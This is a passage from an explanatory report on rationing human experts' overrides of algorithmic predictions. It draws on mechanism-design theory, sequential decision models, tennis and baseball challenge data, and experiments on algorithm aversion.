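In the example, the hit rate is 70 per cent in the first group, 45 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third, so the quota should be about 10. But the groups are coarse, and the hit rate probably declines gradually within the second, so the eleventh and twelfth overrides may still be worth allowing.

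A quota can be too large even when the expert's average hit rate is above 50 per cent. With a quota of 30, the expert is right in 16 overrides, or 53 per cent, and the organisation does better than it would with a ban. But overrides 11 to 30 include 9 right and 11 wrong, so they lose two of the four answers that the first 10 gained. A manager who checks only the average might miss this loss and keep the quota at 30 or even raise it.

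The quota doesn't have to be exactly right. Each override in the last group reduces the number of correct answers by 0.4 on average, so five of them would cancel the remaining gain of two. A quota of 35 would therefore do about as well as a ban, and any smaller quota would do better than both a ban and unlimited overrides.

Estimating the hit rates is harder than applying the rule. An expert whose true hit rate was one half would still get at least seven out of ten overrides right about 17 per cent of the time, so the organisation would need results from many batches, or from several experts with similar skill. It would also need to know about the overrides that the quota prevents, so experts would have to keep recording which other answers they wanted to change and how sure they were. Where nobody learns the outcomes, as with jailed defendants, the organisation couldn't measure the hit rate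 directly even with careful records.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

The one-half rule assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose instead that the model says "no" and the expert, with all the facts, puts the probability of "yes" at p. Leaving the answer alone has an expected cost of p times the cost of a false no. Changing it has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a false yes. So changing "no" to "yes" pays if

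p > cost of a false yes ÷ (cost of a false yes + cost of a false no)

With equal costs, this gives one half again. Changing "yes" to "no" pays if p is below the same threshold.

Suppose a child-protection agency considers a missed case of abuse nine times as bad as a needless visit. The threshold for a visit is then a 10 per cent chance of abuse. An override that sends an investigator is worthwhile if it has more than a 10 per cent chance of being right, while one that cancels a visit needs more than a 90 per cent chance.

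This can completely change how many of the 60 overrides the agency should allow. If all of them send an investigator, unlimited overriding catches 25 cases of abuse but causes 35 needless visits. If a needless visit counts as one unit of harm and a missed case as nine, the gain is 25 × 9 − 35, or 190 units. Even the last 30 overrides gain 60 units, so any quota below 60 would do harm. If all of the overrides cancel visits, the best 10 avoid seven needless visits but miss three abused children, for a net loss of 20 units. The agency should then ban them all. An organisation whose two kinds of error differ this much in harm needs a separate limit for each direction, or a limit on one direction only, like the one Zhao and colleagues placed on downward changes.

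The agency should check the model's threshold before setting a quota. If the model recommends a visit only when abuse is more likely than not, many of the expert's overrides may just correct for a threshold that is too high. Lowering the threshold would correct those cases without overrides, which the expert could then save for cases involving facts the model lacks.

When stakes differ between cases, the expert should rank overrides by expected gain instead of confidence. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 unit in an ordinary case and 10 in a serious one. An override with a 90 per cent chance of being right in the ordinary case gains 0.8 units on average, while one with a 60 per cent chance in the serious case gains 2. Pokharel and colleagues build this into their model, where a caseworker compares the improvement from each possible override with the value of saving the override for later.

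### Experts who cannot rank their cases

If all 60 overrides look equally convincing to the expert, the 10 chosen under a quota will be no better on average than 10 picked at random. If each override is right 42 per cent of the time, it loses about a sixth of a correct answer on average, so the best quota is zero. If each were right 60 per cent of the time, every override would help on average, and the best policy would be no limit. So when an organisation knows how often overrides are right and the expert can't tell which are more likely to be right, no quota in between is better than both of these options. This case matters because Angelova and colleagues found that most of the bail judges they studied made overrides no better than random ones.

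Experts may even be most confident in the overrides that are least likely to be right. If the expert in the example felt surest about the overrides in the weakest group, only about 3 of the first 10 would be right. The number of correct predictions would fall to 156, which is worse than the lottery.

A quota can still limit the worst-case loss when nobody knows how good the overrides are. Suppose either 25 or 35 of the 60 overrides would be right, and the expert can't rank them. Compared with the better policy in each case, a ban loses 10 correct answers if 35 would be right, and free overriding loses 10 if only 25 would be. A quota of 30 loses 5 on average in either case.

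Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023) prove a much more general result in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*. Their decision-maker knows neither what the expert wants nor what information the expert has. She judges each rule by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best she could have done, under the least favourable information. By this measure, no rule improves on the best quota, which here fixes how often she takes each action. This worst-case standard is cautious, however. An organisation with good records of past overrides knows more than this decision-maker and should use those records.

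### What to do when the model improves

Suppose a new version of the model corrects half of the old version's 40 errors, spread evenly over the cases, so that it is right in 180 of 200. The expert's opinions stay the same. In half of the cases where the expert was right to override the old model, the new one already gives the expert's answer, so no override is needed. The first group had 7 right overrides and 3 wrong ones. On average it now has 3.5 right and 3 wrong, so the gain from the whole group falls from 4 correct answers to 0.5.

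Free overriding becomes much more harmful. Only about 12.5 of the remaining overrides are right, while all 35 wrong ones are still there, so the organisation gets 157.5 answers right on average. The expert's overrides cancel more than 12 of the 20 correct answers the model gained.

This depends, however, on which errors the new version corrects. The expert's overrides caught 25 of the 40 errors. If the new version corrects only the other 15, it is right in 175 cases, and the expert's best 10 overrides still add 4 correct cases. A model might improve in this way by weighing the recorded facts better, but if it adds the facts the expert relies on, it will make the overrides unnecessary.

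More data may not be enough to replace the expert. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, study a simpler intervention, in which a person caps the algorithm's answer. For example, if an algorithm recommends charging $5.10 for a gallon of petrol, the station manager might cap the price at $5.00 because the station round the corner charges $4.80. They show that the cap usually adds nothing if the algorithm approaches the best decision as data accumulate and the manager's rule doesn't improve. But the cap can help even with plentiful data if the algorithm ignores competitors, assumes the wrong kind of relationship between price and demand, or learns from contaminated records. An organisation should therefore check why the overrides were right before it cuts a quota.

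### Experts who want something different

The expert in the 200 cases was trying to get the answers right. Some experts have other goals. A lenient instructor, for example, might like to give every student an A. If the university asks about one student at a time, the instructor can always say that this student deserves one. If only a fifth of the class can get an A, the instructor can't add another without taking one away from someone else, and so has a reason to give the As to the best students.

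Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, prove that this kind of budget works for a very wide range of decisions. In one of their examples, two people choose between options *a* and *b*. Each person is equally likely to prefer *a* strongly, *a* weakly, *b* weakly or *b* strongly, and a strong preference is worth twice as much as a weak one. When the two disagree, the one who cares more should win. But if they vote only once, both will claim a strong preference.

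When 100 such decisions are linked, each person must report each of the four preferences exactly 25 times. To exaggerate a weak preference in one decision, a person has to understate a strong one in another, and may then lose the decision that matters more. If the other person's reports look much the same across decisions, this is a bad trade, and honesty is the better strategy.

Some people will still have to lie to stay within the budget. Someone with 28 strong preferences for *a*, for example, must misreport three. But as the number of linked decisions grows, the actual frequencies get closer to the expected ones, and the share of forced lies shrinks towards zero. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the outcomes then approach the ideal ones, without anyone paying for their claims. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, later loosened one of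 the bounds on lying, but the theorem still holds.

Jackson and Sonnenschein credit Robert Townsend with an earlier use of limits on claims. In 1982 he studied a person with an uncertain income and a partner who shares the risk. Limiting how often the person can claim to have had a low income makes the arrangement nearly efficient. An expert who overrides a prediction similarly claims that the case is special, and the organisation often can't check that claim.

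The theorem needs strong assumptions. The decisions must be numerous, independent and of the same kind, and their values must add up. Whoever sets the budget must know how often each preference occurs, which for overrides would mean knowing how many true exceptions to expect. Each person's preferences must depend only on that person's own information, and the target must be efficient, meaning that no other rule would make everyone better off. The budget must also be used exactly, which would force an expert with few exceptions to invent some, whereas an override quota is only a maximum and can be left partly unused.

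Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, work out how many errors a quota can cause when there are few cases or the quota is wrong. They imagine a doctor who prescribes one of three drugs to each of 200 patients and must prescribe each drug a set number of times. If the quota matches the needs of the wider population, chance differences among these 200 will cause at most 10 per cent of them to get the wrong drug, on average. With a very large number of patients, a quota that is one percentage point too low for one drug will make fewer than 2 per cent of prescriptions wrong.

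The errors can outnumber the shortfall because one error can lead to another, which Ball and Kattwinkel call a "cascade of lies". If the quota for the first drug runs out, the doctor may give the next patient the second drug, and then have to move someone who needs the second drug to the third. Errors can't spread this way with yes/no answers, because there is no third option. Ball and Kattwinkel also prove that no other scheme without payments can offer a better guarantee.

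A quota works only if the expert's bias gives him nothing to gain by swapping answers between cases. The lenient instructor meets this condition because he wants to give everyone more As but would still rather give them to better students. If an instructor instead favours the students he likes, he will give them his limited supply of As. The quota will then reduce the number of undeserved As without improving the choice of who gets them.

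### A budget measured in test points

Hiring managers may have both kinds of bias. Hoffman and colleagues found worse hires where managers made more exceptions to a test, and compared full discretion with none. In *Selecting Applicants*, Frankel (2021) looks for the best policy between those two extremes.

In his model, a firm must hire a fixed share of a large pool of applicants. The firm and its manager both see each applicant's test score, and the manager also has a private signal, such as how the interview went. The firm cares only about quality, but the manager also favors some applicants for reasons unrelated to the job, which is her bias. The firm can't tie her pay to results, so it can only restrict which applicants she may choose.

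Suppose the manager prefers one of two applicants with the same test score. The firm can't tell how much of this preference is information and how much is bias, but it can work out the average. If quality, signals and bias all follow normal distributions, and the bias is unrelated to quality, an applicant whom she values one unit more is worth

η ÷ (η + σ²)

units more to the firm. Here η is the variance in her estimates of quality that comes from her private signal, among applicants with the same score, and σ² is the variance of her bias. If the two are equal, the firm should count half of her enthusiasm. The fraction is always above zero, so her preference is still good news about an applicant, and the firm should let her pick her favourites within each score.

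The firm has to control how the manager trades off applicants with different scores. The best contract sets an acceptance rate for each score, and the rate rises with the score along an S-shaped curve from near zero to near 100 per cent. Frankel shows that the firm can get the same result by setting only a minimum average score for the manager's hires and letting her choose anyone she likes within that limit.

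Suppose a manager must hire ten people with an average score of at least 70. If she hires someone with a score of 40, the other nine must average at least 73.3. If she hires a second person with a score of 40, the remaining eight must average at least 77.5. Each low scorer therefore rules out some middling applicants she might have preferred, and the lower the score, the more applicants it rules out. A quota on the number of exceptions would count an applicant two points below the usual standard the same as one 30 points below it.

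The firm should give the manager more discretion by setting a lower minimum when she has better private information, and set a higher minimum when she is more biased. If the test becomes more accurate, the firm should let hiring depend more on the score, which matches the smaller quota for an improved model in the 200 cases. Under some further conditions, a minimum average score remains the best contract even when the firm doesn't know how informed or biased a manager is. Managers with little information and little bias will choose to stay above the minimum. Those at the minimum may be very well informed or very biased, and the firm can't tell which from the scores.

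Frankel assumes that the firm knows the distribution of quality among applicants and how well the test predicts quality. He also assumes that the manager sees all the applicants before choosing, and that the pool is so large that luck averages out. Even in simulations with only 12 to 96 applicants, of whom the firm hired a third, the minimum average achieved a large share of the best possible result and did better than separate acceptance rates for bands of scores.

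The manager in the model knows how reliable her private signal is, but many real experts overrate theirs. One version of Frankel's model can cover this. In it, the test measures one quality, such as technical ability, and the interview measures another, such as social skills. The manager gives the second quality too much weight, perhaps because she thinks interviews reveal more than they do. She still ranks applicants with the same test score exactly as the firm would. Her only mistake is giving up too many test points for a good interview, and the right limit corrects this completely. If she instead ranks applicants with the same score by how much she likes them, the limit can only reduce the harm.

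## How should scarce overrides be spent when cases arrive one by one?

An expert who can see all 200 cases together can rank the possible overrides and use the quota on the best ones. Bail judges and call workers can't do this, because they have to decide each case before they see the next. They have to choose between using an override now and saving it for a stronger case that may never come.

### One override, four cases

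Suppose an expert has one override and will see four cases. Overriding would bring some gain in each case, and every gain between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The expert sees the gain and must either use the override or let the case go for good. The best plan comes from working backwards:

1. With one case left, there is nothing to wait for, so the expert should accept any gain. The average is 0.5.
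2. With two cases left, waiting is worth 0.5, so the expert should accept only a gain above 0.5. This happens half the time, and the gain then averages 0.75. The rest of the time the expert waits and gets 0.5 on average, so the override is worth 0.625 overall.
3. With three cases left, the gain has to exceed 0.625. The override is now worth 0.695.
4. With four cases left, the gain has to exceed 0.695, and the override is worth 0.742.

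If waiting is worth v, one more case raises the value of the override to (1 + v²) ÷ 2.

Using the override on the first case would gain only 0.5 on average. With hindsight, the expert would pick the largest of the four gains, which averages 0.8. The plan therefore achieves about four-fifths of the improvement that hindsight would bring over using the override on the first case.

The expert has to lower the standard for using the override as fewer cases remain. An expert who required a gain of at least 0.8 through the last case would leave the override unused 41 per cent of the time and gain only 0.53 on average.

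For yes/no predictions where both kinds of error are equally bad, an override with chance r of being right has an average gain of 2r − 1. The four thresholds therefore correspond to chances of 85, 81, 75 and 50 per cent. An expert who follows the plan will be right about 92 per cent of the time when using the override on the first case, but only 75 per cent of the time when using it on the last. A hit rate that falls towards the end of each month doesn't necessarily mean that the staff have become careless.

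### What one more override is worth

Pokharel, Das and Fowler solve the general problem of when to use K overrides over T periods. In their model, two households need the same place in each period, and the default rule gives it to the more vulnerable one. A caseworker can use an override to give the place to the other household when it would benefit more. If benefit is unrelated to vulnerability, the less vulnerable household would benefit more in half of the periods.

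Let W(τ, k) be the total gain that a caseworker can expect from k overrides with τ periods left. Let Δ be the gain available now, which is zero if the default is already the better choice. Then

W(τ, k) = average of max{W(τ − 1, k), Δ + W(τ − 1, k − 1)}

The first term in the brackets is the value of passing, and the second is the value of overriding now and having one fewer override later. Overriding pays if

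Δ ≥ W(τ − 1, k) − W(τ − 1, k − 1)

The right-hand side is the value of entering the next period with one more override. In the four-case example, it gives these thresholds for one and two overrides:

| Cases left | Least gain worth taking, one override left | Least gain worth taking, two overrides left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.695 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The expert can be less selective with two overrides than with one, because the second adds 0.579 to the expected total, compared with 0.742 for the first.

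### Rare large gains and similar small ones

Pokharel and colleagues prove that how often the best plan uses overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not on its scale. If every gain in the example were 100 times as large, the thresholds would be too, and the expert would override in the same cases. Adding the same amount to every household's benefit also changes nothing, because the gain from an override is the difference between two households' benefits.

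How much waiting helps depends on how the gains are distributed, even when their average is the same. Suppose the average is 0.5. If each gain is either 0.45 or 0.55, with equal chances, the best plan uses the override on the first case half the time and gains 0.544 on average, only slightly more than using it immediately. If one case in ten offers a gain of 4.1 and the rest offer 0.1, the best plan uses the override on the first case only one time in ten and gains 1.48 on average, about three times as much as using it immediately.

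Pokharel and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with five overrides over 20 periods. The best plan was to save most overrides for the final periods when a few gains were extremely large, and to use them at a nearly constant rate when the gains were more alike. So a child-protection team should save more of its quota if an override could occasionally prevent a death than if all its overrides would bring similar small improvements.

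These results assume that the caseworker sees the true gain before deciding, so she never makes a harmful override. Real experts can only roughly estimate the gain. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that the rule could keep its form if the expert compared the gain she expects, given what she knows, with the threshold. But uncertainty makes waiting less valuable, because an expert who can't recognise the best case when it comes benefits little from saving an override for it.

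### Caseworkers in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared their theory with records from homelessness services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and more intensive. Because the caseworkers had no formal scoring rule, the researchers trained a short decision tree on 34 facts about each household to predict the usual placement, and counted every departure from its prediction as an override. By this measure, 21.3 per cent of placements were overrides, though some of these may just be the tree's mistakes.

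Caseworkers tended to override the tree in favour of whichever kind of place had recently opened up. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, workers had 19 per cent lower odds of choosing a shelter for a household the tree had assigned to transitional housing. The odds of an override in the opposite direction were 10 per cent higher, but that difference could be due to chance. The overall override rate hardly changed.

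In the theory, using an override gives up less when a place is open, so the threshold for using one is lower. The finding fits this, but caseworkers might also fill empty places without thinking about saving overrides for later.

The timing of overrides is harder to interpret. The odds of an override were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. They were also higher in October, when the federal fiscal year starts, than in most later months, and were 41 per cent lower in December. Pokharel and colleagues associate early use of overrides with situations where the gains are similar from case to case, so waiting has little value.

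However, the caseworkers had no explicit quota that reset on Mondays or in October. Fewer staff work at weekends, so difficult households may wait until Monday, when caseworkers may see more cases in which they disagree with the usual placement. The theory also doesn't readily produce such a peak. In the long simulation, similar gains led to a nearly constant rate of overrides. Only one of the two-period examples, with almost identical benefits, led to slightly more overrides in the first period.

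### Players who ration their challenges

Professional sport offers a clearer view of how people ration a fixed allowance. In tennis and baseball, players can challenge an umpire's call, and a camera system then decides whether it was right. The roles are reversed here, because a machine corrects a human. Players also keep a challenge if it succeeds and lose it only if it fails. If q is the chance of success, G the gain from correcting the call and L the value of keeping the challenge for later, then challenging pays if

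q·G > (1 − q)·L

*On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis* (Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues, 2012) covers 2,008 challenges from men's tournaments between 2006 and 2008. Most tournaments allowed each player two failed challenges per set. The researchers had no record of the calls that players let stand, so they inferred willingness to challenge from success rates, since players who challenge when less sure will succeed less often.

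Players succeeded in 40.5 per cent of challenges early in a set and 34.9 per cent late in a set. In tie-breaks, which decide tied sets, the rate was 26.5 per cent. This suggests that players became more willing to risk a challenge as the set neared its end. Late points also tend to matter more, which is a separate reason to challenge. After allowing for this, the researchers still found higher success rates when more of the set remained, although in the strictest comparison, within matches, the difference could be due to chance. Success rates were 5 to 15 percentage points higher when players had one challenge left than when they had two, so players seem to have been more selective with their last one.

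Abramitzky and colleagues estimate that the players got 97 per cent of the benefit that perfect use of challenges would have brought, or between 89 and almost 100 per cent under other assumptions. They fell short mainly because they challenged too little. If they had made the same number of challenges but chosen randomly among the close calls, they would have got 75 per cent.

Baseball has much newer data, because Major League Baseball introduced challenges to ball and strike calls in 2026. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, each team starts a game with two challenges and loses one each time it is wrong. Batters, catchers and pitchers share these challenges. The Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reports 10,557 challenges over the season, or 4.35 per game. Catchers succeeded 59 per cent of the time and batters 49 per cent.

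Figures up to June in Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* show the same decline as in tennis. Teams with both challenges left succeeded in 60 per cent of their challenges in the first inning and 36 per cent in the ninth, normally the last. Teams with only one left succeeded in 46 per cent in the ninth, so they were probably more selective.

The gain from correcting a call varies widely. Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, describe two first-inning calls made when the batter's team had two challenges left. Starling Marte didn't challenge a called third strike that tracking data show was outside the strike zone. The call ended the inning with two teammates on base, and correcting it would have been worth 0.78 runs. In another game, Nathaniel Lowe successfully challenged a first pitch with nobody on base, gaining 0.03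 runs.

A failed challenge would have lost either team about 0.09 runs in later opportunities. A challenge by Marte was justified if he had at least a 10 per cent chance of being right, while Lowe needed 73 per cent. Lowe's success doesn't show that his challenge was a good use of the allowance, and Marte probably lost his team a valuable opportunity by not challenging.

Pipping-Gamón and colleagues calculated the best threshold for every situation by working backwards, then tested the policy on 983 later games.

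| Both teams, per game | Players' decisions | Calculated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 4.59 | 6.14 |
| Success rate | 54.7% | 43.8% |
| Runs gained from corrected calls | 0.452 | 0.536 |

The policy gained 18.5 per cent more runs despite a lower success rate, because it made more challenges and its successful challenges were worth more on average. The comparison uses the pitches that players actually faced, although a corrected call could have changed the rest of the game. It also relies on an estimate of how accurately players see the ball.

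Players in both sports thus respond sensibly to a limit but are too cautious. One reason may be embarrassment. Abramitzky and colleagues note that commentators criticise tennis players for failed challenges and treat a high success rate as good strategy. *Are players challenging enough ABS calls?* (2026), an article on the league's website, quotes the baseball player Cal Raleigh, who said "nobody wants to be selfish" after failing to challenge a wrongly called third strike in a close game. Experts with a quota might hold back for similar reasons if colleagues see each override as using up a shared allowance. But players learn within seconds whether they were right, and experts who rarely get such feedback may not ration their overrides as well.

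### Running out early and using up the rest

*Applying strategies to the tennis challenge system* describes two opposite mistakes. A player who challenges at every reasonable opportunity may have no challenges left for a decisive point, and a cautious player may lose the set with challenges unused.

In baseball, unused challenges seem to be a more common problem than challenges used up too early. In the first 62 games of 2026, teams lost both challenges before extra innings 22 times, but only four of those times were in the first five innings. Teams made no challenges 18 times. Players left 55 wrong calls unchallenged in the ninth inning, when they had little reason to save a challenge, although some of their teams may have had none left. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026), which covers 8,447 challenges from the season, also found that players let many wrong calls stand.

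Running out of challenges rarely matters much in tennis. Tennis Abstract's *How Much Is a Challenge Worth?* simulated 10,000 sets. In only 0.27 per cent of them, a player had no challenge left when one would have succeeded. In longer sets of 85 points, this rose to 0.92 per cent. An organisation can't assume that its experts will run out so rarely because, unlike tennis players, they lose an override even when it is right.

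Overrides also differ from tennis challenges at the end of a period. Players about to lose a set succeeded in only 11 of 37 challenges, but challenging was still sensible because a failed challenge leaves the umpire's call in place and they had no further use for the challenge in that set. A wrong override replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, whatever the date. Suppose an expert has three overrides left on the last day of the month and sees three cases in which the model has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Using all three overrides would lose 0.6 correct answers on average, compared with leaving them unused.

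Experts may still use up their quota on weak cases if they fear that managers will cut it next month when part of it goes unused. A manager who wants experts to save overrides should make clear that nobody has to use the whole quota.

### Carrying unused overrides forward

The number of real exceptions varies from month to month. Suppose exceptions arrive at random, averaging eight a month, and an expert who recognises all of them has a monthly quota of ten overrides. More than ten exceptions will arrive in about 18 per cent of months. Over a year, the quota will block about five justified overrides, even though about 29 permitted overrides go unused in quieter months. A yearly quota of 120 would block almost none.

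Carry-over reduces this mismatch and some of the pressure to use overrides before they expire. Suppose the expert with one override for four cases will receive another for the next four, and can keep the first if it is unused. A spare override adds an average of 0.579 to the total gain in the second batch, so an expert who still has the first override at the fourth case should now reject any smaller gain. Without carry-over, any gain in that case was worth taking. The average total gain over the two batches rises from 1.48 to 1.53, compared with 1.57 if both overrides were available from the start.

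Pokharel and colleagues briefly consider a budget that gains a random number of overrides each period. They argue that their result about shape and scale would still hold, but leave the full analysis to later work.

By this calculation, a longer period is better, but only for an expert who can wait. An impatient expert with two overrides for eight cases might use both on the first two and have none for the other six. Allowing one override for each four cases would save one for the second four. Letting unused overrides carry over gives the same protection, because the second override still isn't available until the second four cases. Carry-over can still lead to a burst of overrides after a quiet stretch, so an organisation may want to cap how many an expert can store.

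Tennis players can't carry unused challenges from one set to the next, but each gets an extra one for a tie-break. In baseball, a team that begins an extra inning without a challenge receives one. These top-ups let players contest a late call in a close match even if they have used up their challenges. An organisation could likewise grant extra overrides when a month brings far more cases than usual, though experts who expect a top-up have less reason to save their overrides.

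## Do quotas improve results when they are tested?

We can't tell from theory whether a quota gives better results than unlimited overrides. In the theory of Pokharel and colleagues, the caseworker never makes a harmful override, so a quota could only make her results worse. If a quota improves results in practice, the reason must be something this theory leaves out, such as people's mistakes, their other aims or their reluctance to use a model at all.

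Only two research teams seem to have randomly assigned people to a quota. One studied lay people who forecast test scores and airline traffic, and the other studied employees who restock vending machines.

### More people accept a model they can change

Dietvorst and colleagues ran their first test in a university laboratory with 288 people, whose average age was 22. Participants forecast the mathematics results of 20 high-school students. They saw nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. The model used only the same nine facts, and the researchers told participants this.

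When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32 per cent chose the model over their own forecasts. The share rose to 73 per cent when they could replace ten of the 20 forecasts, and to 76 per cent when they could move every forecast by up to 10 percentiles. People in the free-use group did not make this choice.

People made smaller errors under either limit, or with free use of the model, than with the all-or-nothing offer. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the larger errors under the all-or-nothing offer to fewer people using the model, not to worse forecasting ability.

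A quota can therefore help without any improvement in the choice of overrides and without preventing any bad ones. If a share u of a group uses the model, then

average error = u × (error of those who use it) + (1 − u) × (error of those who don't)

In a later experiment with the same task, people who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2 percentiles, and people who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5. With these as rough values, raising uptake of the model from 32 to 73 per cent would cut the group's average error from 22.5 to 19.9 percentiles, even if nobody who accepted the model changed any of its forecasts.

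This benefit disappears if an organisation can require its staff to start from the model. It then needs to know whether people with a quota do better than the model alone or people with free overrides. The experiment is poor evidence on both questions. The 27 per cent who turned down the model under the quota never saw its forecasts, while everyone in the free-use group saw all 20. Seeing them seems to have prevented wild guesses, as nobody in the free-use group was off by more than 28 percentiles on average. Comparing the two groups would therefore mix the effect of the quota with the effect of seeing the forecasts.

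### The same quota with airline passengers

The quota did less well in an online experiment with 1,040 people, which Dietvorst and colleagues describe in an earlier version of the paper. Participants forecast the ranks of 20 American states by number of departing airline passengers. They saw each state's name, its number of major airports and its rank on four other measures, such as population and spending on travel. The model was off by 4.3 ranks on average.

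Uptake rose from 47 per cent with no changes allowed to 77 per cent with a quota of ten changes. Limiting each change to five ranks raised it almost as much, to 75 per cent. But people in the quota group were no more accurate than people who could not change the model's forecasts, and they were less accurate than people who could use the forecasts however they liked. The published version of the paper moved this experiment to an online supplement, and its main text mentions only the rise in uptake.

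Dietvorst and colleagues give two reasons why accuracy did not improve even though many more people used a good model. First, people who turn down the model even when they could make some changes to its forecasts may be more careless forecasters. They were off by 9.0 ranks, compared with 7.7 for people who declined it when they could change nothing. Second, some of those who accepted the model made large changes to its forecasts, which made them less accurate.

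Their figures are enough for a rough estimate of how much each reason mattered:

1. With no changes allowed, 47 per cent of people had the model's error of 4.3 ranks and 53 per cent had an error of 7.7. The average is about 6.1.
2. The quota group did about as well, so its average was also about 6.1.
3. In the quota group, the 23 per cent who declined the model had an error of 9.0. For the whole group to average 6.1, the other 77 per cent must have had an error of about 5.2.

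So people who used the model under the quota did about 0.9 ranks worse than the model alone. They changed 7.4 of the 20 forecasts on average, so each change added about 2.5 ranks of error on average. The whole group did about 1.8 ranks worse than the model, with about 1.1 of that coming from people who declined the model and 0.7 from overrides. The estimate treats two similar averages as equal, so it could be off by a few tenths of a rank or more, but it suggests that an enforceable ban would have produced better forecasts than the quota in this task.

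Almost a quarter of the quota group never saw the model's forecasts, which also weakens the comparison with free use. This may be largely why the quota group did worse than the free-use group.

Dietvorst and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied the size of the quota. The number of forecasts participants could change made no detectable difference to how many of them chose to use the model. If that holds generally, a small quota might persuade as many people as a large one. As before, participants allowed ten changes used the model more often than those allowed none, but were no more accurate. The researchers then concentrated on limiting the size of each change, because a quota of ten had not consistently improved accuracy.

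### How people used their ten changes

The earlier version of the paper also describes how people changed the forecasts. The table compares participants who accepted the model under the quota with those in the free-use group.

| | Test scores (percentiles) | Airline passengers (ranks) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts changed under the quota, out of 20 | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Share of people who used all ten changes | 39% | 31% |
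| Forecasts changed with free use, out of 20 (estimate) | about 18 | about 16 |
| Average size of a change under the quota | 12.5 | 5.4 |
| Average size of a change with free use | 9.1 | 3.4 |
| Free use: average of each person's ten largest changes | 12.8 | 4.4 |
| Free use: average for the other ten forecasts | 3.5 | 0.8 |

The estimates in the third row are the average movement across all 20 forecasts divided by the average size of an actual change. The last row is calculated from the averages for all 20 forecasts and for the ten largest changes.

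Most people in the quota groups left some changes unused, although people with no limit changed far more than ten forecasts. One possible reason is that each student appeared on a separate page and participants had to decide before seeing the next, so they may have saved changes for later and never needed them.

The quota roughly halved the number of changes, but people probably gave up their small adjustments and kept the large ones, which limits how much damage a quota can prevent. When people could change forecasts freely, the ten forecasts they changed least moved by only 3.5 percentiles on average. Leaving all ten alone would therefore alter the average error over 20 forecasts by at most 1.8 percentiles. For the airline forecasts, the average would change by at most 0.4 ranks.

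Dietvorst and colleagues point out that people with a quota could save their changes for the forecasts they thought most likely to need them. But a participant may feel most strongly about a forecast that is nearly right. A selection effect would show up as larger model errors in the forecasts people changed than in those they left alone, or as more improvement per change under the quota than with free use. Neither version of the paper reports these comparisons in its main text, but the researchers have posted their data, so someone else could calculate them.

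A large selection effect was unlikely in any case. The participants who forecast test scores had no private information, since they saw exactly what the model used. Those who forecast airline traffic may have had a little, because people know things about a state that a model can't easily get from its name, such as that nobody can drive to Hawaii. Even so, their changes seem to have done more harm than good.

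Ten changes in 20 forecasts is also a very generous quota if exceptions are rare. If one student in 20 were a true exception, people who used all ten changes would be changing at least nine forecasts for ordinary students. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well people would choose if they could change only one or two forecasts.

### Stronger evidence for size limits

Dietvorst and colleagues tested size limits more thoroughly in an online experiment with 816 people. They offered participants a model whose forecasts they could move by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, or not at all. Under the three limits, 71, 71 and 68 per cent of people chose to use the model, compared with 47 per cent of those who could not change its forecasts. People under each of the three limits also made smaller errors than those who could change nothing. On average, they moved the forecasts by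 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles, about half to two-thirds of what the limits allowed.

*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, a later economic experiment, also found that participants were significantly more willing to use an algorithm when they could change its results, even by only a few per cent. People want some control over other people's forecasts too. In another experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, with about 2,000 people, letting participants adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised uptake of a model from 46 to 69 per cent, and uptake of another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent.

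When Sele and Chugunova let people adjust recommendations freely, uptake rose but accuracy fell. To measure any loss of accuracy under a limit on the size of adjustments, researchers have to compare people who all start from the model's prediction.

Dietvorst and colleagues tested a limit on the size of adjustments with 818 people who forecast test scores in two rounds of ten. In the first round, they assigned half of the participants to use the model's forecasts unchanged, let a quarter move them by up to 10 percentiles, and let the rest adjust them freely. Free adjustment led to significantly larger errors than the unchanged model. Errors under the 10-percentile limit fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. People with the limit were about as satisfied with their method as people who adjusted freely, and both groups were more satisfied than those who had to use the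 forecasts unchanged.

Before choosing a method for the second round, participants learned how accurate they had been. Everyone could use the model's forecasts unchanged or use their own. As a third option, some could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and others could adjust them by any amount.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
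| Use the model unchanged | 18.2 |
| Adjust the model's forecasts freely | 20.3 |
| Rely on own forecasts | 24.5 |

Some of these differences may reflect the kind of people who chose each method. But the researchers decided which third option each person was offered, and people offered the size limit did better as a whole than people offered free adjustment. The researchers attribute this to people staying closer to the model under the limit, where they strayed from it by 5.0 percentiles, compared with 7.7 without the limit.

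Limited adjustment did slightly better than the unchanged model, but the difference could easily be chance. The limit removed nearly all the harm from adjustments, and there is no clear sign that the adjustments improved the predictions. This result would be expected if the people making adjustments had no information beyond what the model used, so that the limit only reduced the harm they did.

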